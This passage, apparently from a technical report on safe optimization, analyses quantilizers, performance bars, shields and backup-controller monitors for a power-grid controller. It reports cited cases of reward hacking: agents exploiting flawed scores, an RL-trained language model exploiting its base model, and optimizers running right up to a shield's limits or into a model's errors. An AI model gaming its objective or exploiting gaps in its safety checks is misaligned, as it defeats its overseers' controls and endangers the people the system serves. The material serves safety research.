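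In the comment on lock-in, davidad suggests an objective that targets a distribution of outcomes instead of an average. The developer starts from the futures that the model predicts without the controller and keeps only those in which the goal is met. The controller should then make the actual distribution of outcomes diverge as little as possible from the distribution over those remaining futures. Suppose eight companies are equally likely to be the largest electricity supplier in the futures without blackouts. A controller that prevents blackouts but also fixes which company comes first incurs a penalty of log₂ 8, or 3 bits, for that unnecessary control. The controller is still minimizing a quantity, but that quantity depends on the probabilities of outcomes, so the controller can't improve its score just by pushing one good result further. This objective depends on the model being right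 about which outcomes occur together.

### When the bar is close to the maximum

Critics of satisficing can object that a high bar limits little. If the best policy scores 100 and the bar is 99, any policy that clears it is likely to be nearly as extreme as the best one. Suppose the developer raises the bar until only 20 of the 1,000 policies clear it. A search in random order then returns one of the five with probability 25%, up from 2.5%. If only those five clear it, every search returns one of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also supports the objection, with a theorem showing that misrankings occur even among near-optimal policies. Competition may lead developers to raise their bars, and Dalrymple's 98% cap is already close to the maximum.

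The best reply is that a small difference in score can mean a large difference in behaviour. In the battery example, two batteries already exceed the 98% cap, while a controller that aimed for 99.9999% would need six. If gaining the last fraction of a percent takes extreme measures, a cap just below it can remove the need for most of them. The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to their language-model experiments also shows diminishing returns. A search that goes half as far as the point where the real gain peaks gets 75% of the peak gain, and one that goes two-thirds as far gets 89%. Stopping early would lose fairly little of the gain in that setting, although no verifier had screened the answers.

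This reply assumes that the score rises gradually as behaviour becomes more extreme, but an error in the model can make it jump. Suppose the best of the 995 honest policies scores 95 and the five exploiting ones score 100. A bar of 96 looks moderate to a developer who sees only the model's maximum of 100, but only those five can clear it. Lowering the bar to 90 would let honest policies through, but the developer cannot learn from the model that this is necessary.

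Evidence from outside the model can show that a performance bar is achievable without exploiting the model's errors. For example, if field measurements show that grid operators already run the system at a level worth 85 points, then at least one policy can meet a bar of 85 without exploiting those errors, provided that the operators' own practice passes the safety check and the model scores it correctly. A bar set as a percentage of the model's maximum might be reachable only by policies that exploit errors in the model.

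## Choosing at random among acceptable policies

A developer who sets a performance bar and then tries policies in random order leaves part of the choice to chance. The quantilizer is a rule of this kind that comes with a guarantee. It draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. Jessica Taylor developed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a base that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that can only take actions the base includes.

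### The bound

Let D(a) be the probability that the base gives to action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer gives to it. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. (An action on the cut-off gets whatever is left over.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

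Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base's. The proof requires only that the cost is never negative, so the bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or includes it in the score. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base.

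Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other rule offers a better guarantee against costs of this kind. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, its expected cost exceeds the bound whenever all the cost comes from that action. A rule that always takes the action with the best mix of high score and similarity to the base has this weakness, because it makes that action certain. The quantilizer still maximizes expected score, but the 1/q limit restricts how far it can move from the base, so it gives the best actions as much probability as that limit allows.

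### The draw from the 1,000 policies

In the grid example, the five policies that overload power lines violate the safety specification 50% of the time, and the other 995 violate it 1% of the time. Suppose the base distribution gives all 1,000 policies the same probability. The five each score 100 in the model, and the rest have scores spread evenly from 50 to 95.

| q | Policies in the draw | Average score in the model | Chance of drawing one of the five | Real violation probability | Guaranteed ceiling |
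|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 72.6 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 84.0 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 90.8 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 96.0 | 25% | 13% | 62% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 100 | 100% | 50% | None |

With q at 0.2, the draw includes the five policies with a 50% violation probability and 195 with a 1% probability, so the actual violation probability is (5 × 50% + 195 × 1%)/200, or about 2.2%. A maximizer's would be 50%. The ceiling is the base's average of 1.245% divided by 0.2, or about 6.2%. It is higher than the actual figure because it allows for the possibility that the top 200 policies account for all the risk in the base.

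*Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes quantilizing because developers can adjust q in a way that seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. For example, in the table, a developer who lowers q from 0.2 to 0.02 sees the average score rise by about five points but can't see the violation probability rise from 2.2% to 13%.

How far a developer can safely lower q depends on how extreme the errors in the score can be. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), narrowing selection to a smaller top fraction keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error. As extreme errors become more common, narrowing stops helping and eventually makes the real result worse.

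### What verification adds to the draw

A random draw gives little protection when dangerous policies are common near the top of the ranking. Suppose another 100 candidates score above 95 by taking risks that the model represents correctly. Without verification, the top 200 would contain 105 dangerous policies, and the draw would pick one of them more than half the time. The verifier rejects those 100, so the only dangerous policies left are the five that exploit the model's error.

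Verification also improves the guarantee. A policy that passes has a real violation probability of at most ε + δ(π), where δ(π) is the gap between reality and the nearest model. Since δ(π) is never negative, the quantilizer's bound applies to it:

expected real violation probability ≤ ε + (average gap under the base)/q

In the example, the violation probability is 49 percentage points above the limit for the five policies and no higher than the limit for the rest, so the average excess across all policies is 0.245 points. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1.2 points, and adding the 1% limit gives 2.2%, which matches the real figure and is far below the earlier ceiling of 6.2%. The certificate limits the risk that the model can represent, and the random draw limits how much the developer's selection can magnify any other risk.

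However, verification can also magnify hidden risks. If a fraction p of the base passes the check, each passing policy becomes 1/p times as likely. Drawing from the top fraction q of those policies can multiply its probability by another 1/q, so expected hidden harm can be up to 1/(pq) times that of the base. For example, if the base is what grid operators do now and only a tenth of it passes a strict new specification, a draw from the top fifth of that tenth can have up to 50 times the operators' expected harm in ways that the verifier doesn't check. The example with 1,000 policies avoids this problem only because its base was uniform over policies that had already passed.

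### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is only useful if the developer knows that the base seldom causes harm. ARIA's sample specification allows harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's bound alone meets that limit only if the base causes harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 runs without any harm, or over 270 years for one control room at three shifts a day.

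A uniform distribution over a list of policies has no such record, and it depends on who wrote the list. If someone adds 95 near-copies of an exploiting policy to the 1,000, then 100 of the top 200 are exploiters, and a random draw from those 200 has a 50% chance of picking an exploiter. Even without bad intent, most of the policies might overload lines if the original 1,000 had come from 1,000 training runs that all maximized the score in the same faulty model.

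For complex tasks, the obvious alternative is to use a model trained to imitate trusted people as the base, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimizer can exploit such a model. They studied a closely related method that penalizes an agent for moving away from its base, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a new situation, even an ideal imitator must give some probability to simple behaviour, meaning behaviour a short program can describe, that the people it imitates would never show. An optimizer can then amplify that probability while staying close to the imitator. Behaviour that gets close to the maximum reward is often simple in this sense. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because something simple and unprecedented can always still happen.

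Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model by reinforcement learning, using the openly available model Mixtral as the base. The trained model exploited the fact that Mixtral rarely rules out simple behaviour. They call this bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute it for realistic tasks. This is a strong objection to using a learned base in unfamiliar conditions, but it matters less for a grid controller whose specification keeps it within conditions that the operators have often handled.

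### When bad policies are common

Quantilizing works best against errors that affect only a small part of the base. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a continuous, bounded world, a measure of success can agree closely with human values almost everywhere and still lead a sufficiently strong optimizer to the worst possible state. The proof adds a thin spike to the measure at that state. The paper suggests quantilizers as a way forward but doesn't test them. If the spike covers 0.1% of the base, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ends up there at most 1% of the time.

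Cross and colleagues also give a smaller example of a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A maximizer that mistakenly values the crash most always chooses it. Drawing at random from the two settings the system values most still causes a crash half the time, and even a uniform draw from all four causes one a quarter of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold, and stays there. The agent's average loss is close to zero if the observed reward is false in only a small fraction of states.

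Heitzig objects that unsafe ways of achieving a goal may not be rare enough. If 300 of the 1,000 policies overloaded lines and scored highest, a draw from the top 200 would always pick one of them. Even a draw from all 1,000 would do so 30% of the time. He prefers explicit safety criteria, which work better when the developer can write down what makes a plan unsafe but don't protect against harms they leave out.

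The same problem arises when gaining power is useful for many different goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) counts quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules that tend to seek power. If most high-scoring policies for running a grid take control of extra batteries, most policies in the top fraction will too.

### Drawing again and again

If the grid controller draws a new policy from the top 200 every day, it has a 92% chance of running one of the five exploiting policies at least once in 100 days. If it draws once and keeps the result, the chance is 2.5%. Both methods give the same expected number of days under an exploiting policy, 2.5 out of 100, but a single draw is much safer when one bad day could cause permanent damage.

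The bound is weaker for a controller that draws a new action at every step. Each draw can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of H actions can become up to (1/q)^H times as likely. With q = 0.2, that factor is nearly 10 million after ten steps, so the bound gives almost no protection against harm that comes from a combination of ordinary-looking actions.

Drawing the whole sequence at once keeps the factor at 1/q but gives up most of the improvement over the base. Suppose the base scores 80 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the days are independent and normally distributed. A draw from the top fifth of single days averages 94, while a draw from the top fifth of 100-day sequences averages only 81.4 a day, because good and bad days mostly cancel out. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

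One way around this is to let the controller visit each state at most 1/q times as often as the base does. The same proof then covers any cost that depends on time spent in particular states, such as hours with an overloaded line. Linear programming can find the best policy under this limit for a finite Markov decision process.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) limits state visits more softly, by penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change in how often each state occurs. In its experiments, agents without a penalty exploited the flawed reward in every environment. Penalizing changes in actions instead of state visits did no better than the base policy in simulations of blood-sugar control and pandemic policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adds the max-min rule to this approach. These methods still use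 a trusted base, but they suit controllers better than drawing each action separately.

### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers in three games whose scores differed from the real aim. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its score by leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize that score leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In the third, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned its score for being far to the right. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

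Quantilizers achieved the real aim better than the maximizing agents in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, selecting the top 1% of demonstrations helped substantially with the robot but did somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only game in which the theory guaranteed a result, and quantilizing did only moderately well there. The experiments, none of which had a verifier, are good evidence that staying near human behaviour prevents this kind of exploitation, and weaker evidence that it's worth selecting the top fraction of that behaviour.

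Carey also notes that Mishra and colleagues independently invented quantilizing in 2017 as a way to plan inside a learned world model. This use is closer to guaranteed-safe AI than the games are, although Mishra's group didn't analyse in much detail why it worked.

Later research on language models has studied how strongly to select for high scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which picking the top-scoring answer from too many candidates inevitably reduces real quality when the score is flawed. Its method, HedgeTune, searches for the right strength of selection, and it significantly outperformed taking the top-scoring answer. A developer could tune q for a grid controller in a similar way, but would need to measure real results at several values of q. Such measurements are feasible for fuel costs but not for a blackout that should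 happen once in 10,000 runs.

### Randomizing for other reasons

A controller can also randomize to maximize its score. In a constrained Markov decision process, the goal is the highest score that keeps some other quantity, such as violation probability, within a limit. Suppose a cautious schedule scores 80 with a violation probability of 0.2%, and a fast one scores 100 with 1.8%. If the limit ε is 1%, only the cautious schedule passes on its own. A controller that tosses a fair coin between them scores 90 on average and has a violation probability of exactly 1%, so it passes too. Randomizing uses all the risk the specification allows, and half the time the controller runs a schedule that would fail the check by itself.

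Randomizing can also hedge against a worst-case model, as when a driver tosses a coin to choose between two roads, one of which is closed. Suppose one policy has a violation probability of 1.6% in one world model and 0.2% in another, and a second policy has the reverse. Each breaks a 1% limit in its worst case, but choosing between them with equal probability gives a violation probability of 0.9% in both models. An attacker who saw the result of the coin toss could raise the risk back to 1.6%. Mixing also does not reduce the risk from an error that both policies share and neither model contains.

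The Open Agency Architecture's bargaining solver randomizes, apparently for fairness. davidad gave drand as an example of a source of random numbers. It is a public service, run jointly by several organizations, that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. Stakeholders could use it to check that nobody had rigged a draw between bargaining outcomes. But every outcome in the draw would be Pareto-optimal, so randomizing wouldn't make the deployed policy any less extreme.

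The same service could keep a developer from privately redrawing a quantilizer's policy until they like the result. If the developer draws ten times from the top 200 and keeps the policy with the highest score, the chance of deploying one of the five rises from 2.5% to 22%. To prevent this, the developer could publish the list of policies, the base distribution and q in advance, and commit to using the random number that drand will publish at a set time.

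### What the draw costs when verification is sound

If the model is right and the verifier is sound, the random draw reduces performance without adding any safety that the specification requires. If overloaded lines really do stay cool, for example, the maximizer scores 100 and a draw from the top 200 averages 90.8, and both meet the 1% limit. *When to use quantilization* points out that a developer can safely optimize within the base if nothing in it causes hidden harm.

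The draw therefore gives up 9.2 points per run to reduce the risk of a violation. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that overloaded lines overheat. If they do, the draw lowers the violation probability from 50% to 2.2%. Leaving aside any difference in real scores if the lines overheat, the draw is worthwhile if a violation is at least as bad as losing about 1,900 points, the score from 19 perfect runs. A large blackout might well be that bad, but a brief drop in voltage probably isn't. If the top 200 policies all scored within a point of the best one, the draw would give up at most one point per run, and the threshold would fall to about 200 points.

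## Shields and backup controllers

Performance bars and random draws restrain the search for a policy, whereas a shield filters the actions of whatever policy the search finds. It checks each action just before the controller carries it out and replaces any whose calculated risk is too high, so the controller can maximize freely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning. In all its experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most they learned better. According to the paper, the main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

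### Blocking risky actions

Early shields blocked every action that could lead to a violation with any probability above zero. Hardly anything a power grid controller does would pass that test. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compared risks instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Build a safety model, a Markov decision process that leaves out everything irrelevant to safety. For the video game Pac-Man, it includes the positions of the player and the ghosts, and how the ghosts tend to move, but not which dots the player has eaten.
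2. Use a model checker to calculate the risk of each action in each state. This is the probability of a violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.
3. Block the actions that fail a threshold rule.
4. Let the controller choose among the rest. The safest action always passes, so there is always a substitute.

For a parameter δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows action a in state s if:

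δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

When δ is 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and when δ is 0, it allows all of them. When δ is 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. Suppose a grid controller can hold a line at its present load (0.1% risk), raise the load slightly (0.15%), or overload the line (5%). The shield allows the first two and blocks the overload. Because the limit is relative, the shield would also allow an action with a 20% risk during a storm if the safest action had a 10% risk.

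Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on a simple learning agent over 300 training games, looking ten steps ahead.

| Pac-Man maze | Average score without shield | With shield | Games won without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

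With three or four ghosts, a ten-step warning was often too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. These results come from early training, when the unshielded agents lost nearly every game, so they show that a shield helps an inexperienced agent but provide little evidence about strong optimizers.

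If the agent's score stops improving, the shield also lowers δ until the agent makes progress again. This keeps an overcautious shield from paralysing the agent, but it could be risky with a strong optimizer because it lets a maximizer take less safe actions whenever the safer ones stop improving its score.

### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

A shield that either allows or blocks an action needs a definite answer to questions such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, but a camera provides only a probability. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the probability. Their shield consists of a short logic program containing the safety rules, with sensor readings as inputs, which calculates how likely each action is to be safe. It then adjusts the whole policy:

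new probability of a = old probability of a × P(a is safe) / P(the old policy's action is safe)

In their example, a car's policy accelerates half the time. There is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards one causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating is safe 28% of the time. If all the other actions were perfectly safe, the shielded car would accelerate 22% of the time, and its risk of crashing would fall from 36% to 16%.

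The adjusted policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the logic program, but the formula doesn't limit the risk. If the original policy always accelerates, the adjusted one does too, because the division brings the probability back to 1. A policy that training has made nearly deterministic would therefore change very little. Yang and colleagues address this by adding a penalty for unsafe policies during training. The formula also lets the learning algorithm take account of the shield, which is difficult when a shield only rejects actions.

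In three games, agents using their method committed about half as many violations as agents with no shield and about a quarter fewer than agents with a rejecting shield, and scored slightly higher than both. In the car-racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfectly accurate sensors, because they didn't capture the car's inertia.

### How small risks add up

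Suppose a shield allows any action that adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a violation. A controller that takes such an action at every one of 1,000 steps has a violation probability of:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Every action passed the check because the check assumes the controller will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which this controller never does. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can break the specification with high probability. A stricter limit of 0.001% per step would keep the total risk below 1%, but it would stop the controller from taking a single 0.5% risk in an emergency, even if it took no other risks all year.

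A bound on the whole run avoids both problems. In Dalrymple's ARIA thesis, the gatekeeper limits the share of entire trajectories that are unsafe, for every plausible starting condition. A shield can enforce such a limit by keeping a running total of the risk. With a limit of 1%, it would allow ten actions that each carry a 0.1% risk, for a combined risk of 0.996%. An eleventh would exceed the limit, so the shield would then allow only the safest actions.

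Keeping a total of the risk is harder when chance affects the run. Suppose half of all days are hot and the other half are windy. On either kind of day, the controller can choose a cheap schedule with a 2% risk of a violation or an expensive one with no risk. If it takes the cheap schedule only on hot days, or only on windy days, its overall risk is 1%, which is within the limit. If it takes the cheap schedule on both, its risk is 2%, which is over the limit. On a hot day, a shield cannot detect what the controller would have done if the day had been windy. If the shield blocks the cheap schedule, it may be interfering with a safe controller, and if it allows the schedule on both kinds of day, it lets an unsafe one through.

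Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both enforce the limit on every controller and leave every safe controller alone. They describe three ways to compromise:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on the other kind of day. It allows the cheap schedule on both, so the real risk can reach 2%.
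- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other kind of day. It enforces the limit but never allows the cheap schedule.
- A constructed shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and grants exceptions one at a time, after checking that even the worst controller it would now allow stays within the limit. If a hot day comes first, it grants the exception for hot days and refuses it for windy ones.

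The third kind worked best in tests, where the pessimistic shield was almost as strict as one that allows no avoidable risk. The third kind can also learn its exceptions while the controller is in use, but only between runs, because adding them during a run can allow unsafe controllers. In a simulated power-management task, an agent trained only for performance had a violation probability of 47.9%. A shield that checked each step separately left this unchanged. A constructed shield with a 5% limit reduced it to 5.0% and still allowed 85% of the agent's choices.

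### Main controller, monitor and backup

When a shield blocks an action, it has to find a substitute, and a single action may not be enough. An aircraft on a collision course, for example, needs a whole manoeuvre. The simplex architecture, which is older than shields for reinforcement learning, uses a separate backup controller for this. An advanced main controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to the simpler backup when the main controller could soon cause a violation. The monitor has to check that the backup could still recover after the main controller's next command. Checking only that the next state is safe isn't enough, because a fast-moving system may already be unable to avoid a later violation.

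In the traditional design, engineers prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is difficult for anything with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under software control.) At each step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
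2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with this one and ends somewhere the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence in a model of the system. If it is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old sequence.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence.

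The safety proof shows that a safe sequence is always available, because the system starts with one stored and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one. This holds whatever either controller does, as long as the model is right and the monitor checks correctly. Mehmood and colleagues note that a monitor that rejected every proposal would also be safe. Their second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the main controller always keeps control.

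One test of the design used simulated F-16s that start around a circle and fly towards the opposite side. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones and intended mainly for two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while the new design kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above its required minimum of 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the new design kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft fell into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

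ARIA's theses adopted this design. Dalrymple's revision called for a backup policy, and Ammann's version lists all three parts. Ammann also wants the monitor to check whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment, whereas the monitor in Black-Box Simplex assumes the model is correct.

A power grid is a harder case than a car or an aircraft because it has to keep supplying power. The nearest equivalent to stopping might be to return to the operators' ordinary schedule with plenty of reserve. That is safe only if the schedule can cope with whatever demand and weather come next.

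### How large a system a shield can handle

The Pac-Man safety models had up to about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game. Jansen and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by looking only ten steps ahead and splitting it into pieces of about a million states. The largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

Guarantees for whole runs are still limited to much smaller systems. The largest model that Heck and colleagues used in 2026 had 87,000 states, fewer than 17 on-off switches can produce. The shields were fast enough, with the slowest handling about 700 checks a second, and none used more than 500 megabytes of memory. But the method requires complete knowledge of the Markov decision process. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which aims to make shields simple to set up, also demonstrates them in small grid worlds.

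Logic-based shields run into a similar problem when they look further ahead. In Yang and colleagues' work, looking four steps ahead instead of one raised the time for an evaluation from 0.01 seconds to 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that specifying the future steps exactly may be cumbersome. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues more generally that methods of this kind assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need the full dynamics, or fail to scale to large domains.

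Black-Box Simplex avoids much of this work because it checks one planned route from the current state instead of every state the system could be in. The test with 15 aircraft had 240 continuous variables, and the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. The aircraft followed a deterministic model, so each check needed only one simulation. With uncertainty, the monitor has to calculate all the states the system could reach. That took about two milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear dynamics, but would be much harder for the aircraft. This approach would probably suit a national grid better than a table of every state, although the systems in these experiments were far smaller than a grid.

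### At the edge of what the shield allows

If taking more risk raises the score, the best policy behind a shield will usually go right up to the limit. Suppose a shield lets a power line carry up to 100 megawatts. The safety model treats this as safe in all weather, but on hot, still days the real line overheats above 95. A controller that never needs more than 80 megawatts is safe despite the error. One that maximizes the power delivered will learn to run the line at 99 or 100, which the shield allows, and will overheat it on every hot, still day.

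The remaining margin can be thin. In the aircraft experiment, the closest pair among the 15 aircraft were only half a foot outside the limit. Nobody had trained the main controller to get close to other aircraft. It just headed for its destination, and the monitor intervened only when necessary. Mehmood and colleagues consider this limited intervention an advantage. With four aircraft, the original system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart but required long detours, while the new design let them come within 1,600 feet. The 1,500-foot limit was three times the distance that counts as a near collision, so a small error in the model would have done no harm. Engineers routinely add a margin like this, and it works if it is larger than the error.

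Heck and colleagues tested constructed shields on four tasks with three risk limits each, and their results suggest that agents trained only for performance tend to use up the risk they are allowed. These agents ended up at the limit in 8 of the 12 cases, compared with 2 for agents trained to prefer safe choices and 5 for agents that acted at random. This results partly from the shield's design, which grants each agent as many of its past choices as the limit permits. Even so, a developer who sets a 5% limit for a strong optimizer should expect a risk of about 5%, plus any risk the model leaves out.

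Training the controller with the shield switched on has practical benefits. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* reports that shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations, whereas an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule. A controller trained without its safety filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, and the filter's corrections can make it perform worse. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found in simulations and with a real drone that a controller trained with the filter learns to account for it and performs better.

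*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the best performance achievable within the safety constraint. This is good news for a developer with an accurate safety model, but less reassuring if the model has errors, because the highest-scoring policy that the filter allows is also the one most likely to depend on those errors.

Controllers can also come to depend on their shields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent will be "overly reliant" on its shield if the developer suddenly switches it off, and recommends withdrawing the shield gradually. This dependence could also be dangerous if a shield fails during operation or if changes to the grid make its model inaccurate.

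There is also evidence that a flawed shield can still prevent many violations. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021), the shield relied on a world model the agent had learned from experience, which was bound to contain errors. The agent still committed only about a seventh as many violations as an unshielded one. If optimizers always found and exploited the gaps in a shield, the improvement should have been much smaller. However, the agents were fairly weak, and none of these experiments tested optimizers of increasing strength behind the same flawed shield, which would be the most direct test.

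Delgrange gives a hypothetical example of the kind of gap a stronger optimizer might find. A warehouse delivery robot discovers that a corridor it has rarely visited is a rewarding shortcut. Its world model predicts that the corridor is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until there is enough data about it. The example has the same structure as that of the five grid policies that overload lines. A shield built from a model in which overloaded lines stay cool would allow all five policies, just as the verifier did.

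A monitor that compares the model's predictions with sensor readings might catch errors in the model. If overloaded power lines take half an hour to fail and a sensor shows after ten minutes that they are hotter than predicted, the monitor can hand control to the backup in time. This protects against errors nobody suspected, which a shield alone can't do. It works only if the right sensors are in place and the harm develops slowly enough. If the first overload brings down a line within seconds, the backup will take over a grid that is already failing.

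## What robust and chance-constrained control does

Control engineers have long had to keep machines safe while an optimizer runs them using an imperfect model. Their main method is model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly measures the system, uses a model to find the best series of actions over the next few minutes or hours, and carries out only the first. Replanning corrects many errors before they grow, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) distinguishes it from methods that explicitly allow for uncertainty. In those methods, the optimizer still searches for the best plan, but within tighter limits.

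### Planning inside a tighter limit

Suppose a controller runs the pump of a water tank. Each hour, the level changes as follows:

x′ = x + u + w

Here x is the tank's level in metres above or below a target, u is what the pump adds or removes, and w is unpredicted inflow or use. The level must stay within 1 metre of the target, and w never exceeds 0.2 metres in either direction. Electricity is cheap at night, so the cheapest plan fills the tank to the limit before morning. If the controller plans to reach exactly 1 metre above the target, any unpredicted inflow pushes the level over the limit.

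Robust control avoids this by planning for an imaginary tank without disturbances, whose level is z. In the real tank, the controller pumps the planned amount and also corrects the whole gap between x and z. After each hour, the gap consists only of that hour's disturbance, so it is at most 0.2 metres. The real level therefore stays within 1 metre as long as:

|z| ≤ 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

A planned level of 0.81 would be too high because the controller has to act before it knows the disturbance, which could raise the actual level to 1.01. Engineers call the band of possible levels around the plan a tube, and lowering the limit from 1 to 0.8 constraint tightening. The controller still looks for the plan that best meets its objective within the tighter limit.

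The width of the tube depends on how the controller corrects errors. The textbook *MPC book 2nd edition 4th printing* uses the same equation to show that the tube grows without bound if errors are not corrected. In the tank, five worst-case hours would then use up the whole metre. If the controller corrected half the gap each hour, the tube would settle at 0.4 metres and the planned level would have to stay within 0.6 metres. The pump would need 0.2 metres an hour of spare capacity for these corrections, so engineers also tighten the limit on planned pumping.

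*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies constraint tightening to a two-wheeled balancing robot whose input is disturbed by at most 0.075 volts. Feedback shrinks earlier errors by 18.5% at each step, so the margin levels off at about 5.4 times its first-step size.

Checking a plan directly against every possible sequence of disturbances can take more than a million constraints, according to the textbook. Tubes avoid this because engineers can calculate the margins in advance. The method in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) needs no more computation during operation than a controller that ignores disturbances.

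### Always having another plan

A planner that looks six hours ahead might drain the tank, because its plan ignores demand after that. When demand peaks in the seventh hour, there may be no pumping schedule that keeps the level within its limits, and then the optimizer has no solution to return.

Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, whatever the disturbances do within their bound. The usual proof works like this:

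1. Every plan must end in a terminal set, a range of states in which a simple fixed rule can keep the system within its limits forever.
2. After carrying out the first action, the controller still has the rest of the plan.
3. It adds one action from the fixed rule to the end, which gives it a complete plan that still respects the limits.

The optimizer may find a better plan, but it can always use this one, much as the monitor in the Black-Box Simplex design always has a stored safe sequence. With a tube, recursive feasibility also means the real system never breaks its limits. *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control* (2024) states this for a controller that minimizes a cost function inside the tube.

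The guarantee depends on the disturbance bound and a feasible start, and it can have other conditions too. The theorem in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) covers every disturbance within the assumed bound. If a calculated value is small enough, it also guarantees that the actuators won't reach their limits. Otherwise, engineers have to check this on the running system.

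### When disturbances have no hard limit

Many disturbances have no obvious maximum, and planning for the worst one imaginable can make a controller uselessly cautious. A chance constraint instead allows violations with a small probability ε. Suppose w follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The margin below the upper limit, by the formula in *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024), is then:

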